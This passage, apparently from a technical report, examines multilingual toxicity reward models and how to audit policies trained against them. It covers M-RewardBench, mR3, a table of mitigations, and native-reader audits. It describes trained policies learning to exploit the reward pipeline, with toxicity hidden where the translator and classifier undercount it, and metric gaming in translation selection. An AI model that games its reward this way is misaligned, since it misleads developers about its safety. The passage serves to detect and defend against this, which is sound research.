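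Much of the gain comes from a weak starting point. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, scored 91.3 on the same test without any reward training, and 90.4 after the mR3 training. A capable general model with a good prompt may judge toxicity as well as one given reward training. Either kind of judge has an advantage over a translator because it can recognise a slur even if English has no equivalent. However, writing out its reasoning could take longer than translating the output.

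Other multilingual reward models lose accuracy outside English. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English test of reward models into 23 languages to build *M-REWARDBENCH*. Language models prompted as judges lost about 3% on average, while classifiers and models trained with DPO lost more than 8%. On safety questions, the change among the ten best models ranged from a gain of 2.9 points to a loss of 11.7. Replacing the NLLB translations with Google's improved scores by 1% to 3%, so part of the apparent weakness came from the translations. Because the questions were originally in English, the test provides little evidence about abuse specific to other languages. Gureja and colleagues also caution that a reward model with a better benchmark score may not produce a better policy.

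Anugraha and colleagues used mR3 to choose preference pairs for training on chat and mathematics. The policy's win rate against GPT-4.1 mini rose from 39.1% to 45.2% across 23 languages. Nobody has published a training run that uses mR3 to reduce toxicity.

The table sets out how far researchers have tested each measure in training. All of the tests used other rewards.

| Measure | Fault it addresses | Closest test in training | Main cost |
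|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of English and native scores | Abuse lost in translation | Sum of translated and direct scores, for reasoning | More false flags |
| Translation-quality gate | Failed or unfaithful translation | None with a fixed translator | Extra model call; hard-to-translate text gets no English score |
| Several translators | Errors peculiar to one translator | None | One more translation per output for each |
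| Calibration by language | Scores on different scales | None | Clean and toxic text in every language |
| Language check | Replies in the wrong language | Translation and reasoning | Lower accuracy if it also covers reasoning |
| Helpfulness or quality term | Refusals and empty replies | Safety training; Norwegian chat | A judge call per output |
| Multilingual reward model | All translation errors | Preference training for chat and mathematics | Slower scoring |

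### Why the training pipeline cannot audit itself

A developer cannot use the reward to check whether any of these measures worked. In the three-type example (at β = 0.2), the training pipeline would flag 16 of 10,000 outputs from the trained policy as toxic, while native readers would flag 233. Scoring a million outputs would make the pipeline's estimate more precise but would not correct the undercount.

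Afrin and Shihab prove that adding scorers doesn't solve this. If we raise the assumed true quality of one output by some amount and lower every scorer's error by the same amount, the scores don't change. For example, if the English and native scorers both give an output 0.1, it may be clean, or it may have a true toxicity of 0.9 that both underestimate by 0.8. The scorers agree equally well in either case, so only outside evidence can show which is true.

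A separate scorer can also mislead if it is closely related to the one used in training. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a model write 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence and used the COMET metric to choose one. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a human translation, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Choosing with BLEURT, which correlates strongly with COMET, also distorted COMET's scores. By analogy, a second classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments would be a poor check on a policy trained against toxic-bert.

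*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) follows a better practice, using one quality estimator only to select translations and reporting results with five other metrics and a human evaluation for English to Japanese.

### An audit with native readers

An audit starts with a second pipeline, whose translator and English classifier played no part in training and come from different developers and data. Running it takes little enough compute to do so on every checkpoint. If measured toxicity falls on the training pipeline but not on the second one, the policy has probably learned to exploit the first. A fall on both is weaker evidence that it has not, because both translators will lose a slur that has no English equivalent.

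The second part therefore needs native readers with an agreed definition of toxicity. They should see the original output and its prompt, but not the translation or the scores. When Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to check their benchmark, between 80% and 87% of choices initially matched the expected ones. Most mismatches occurred because people preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after the researchers refined the data and settled those cases. At least two people should read each output independently. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in a single reference judge cannot be distinguished from errors shared by all the scorers, but that two references with independent errors make it possible to separate them.

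Readers should spend most of their time on high-reward outputs, since any hidden abuse will be there. In the example policy, a random sample of 100 such outputs would miss it entirely 11% of the time, but a sample of 300 almost never would. If readers find nothing toxic in 300, the true rate is probably below 1%. Checking only outputs on which the scorers disagree would save effort but miss the errors they have in common. A smaller sample of low-reward outputs would show how often the reward penalises harmless speech. Some hidden abuse may predate training, so readers should also judge the starting model's outputs for the same prompts, mixed in without labels.

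Developers should report the results for each language separately. If toxicity falls from 10% to 1% in 16 languages but doubles to 20% in a seventeenth, the average is only 2.1%. *GRPO Beyond English* found similar damage in reasoning, where some Qwen3 models trained only on Swahili or Telugu kept their ability in that language but did far worse on tasks with English content. The audit should therefore include languages left out of training and test ordinary usefulness.

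The audit mainly requires people's time. In Samuel and colleagues' study, each reader took 15 to 20 hours to compare 300 pairs of long answers. At that pace, two readers in each of 17 languages would need 510 to 680 hours in total, though judging single, shorter outputs should be quicker. A developer can use the abuse the readers find to retrain the native scorer, but the next audit then needs new prompts and newly sampled outputs, because a scorer will usually do well on the examples it was trained on.
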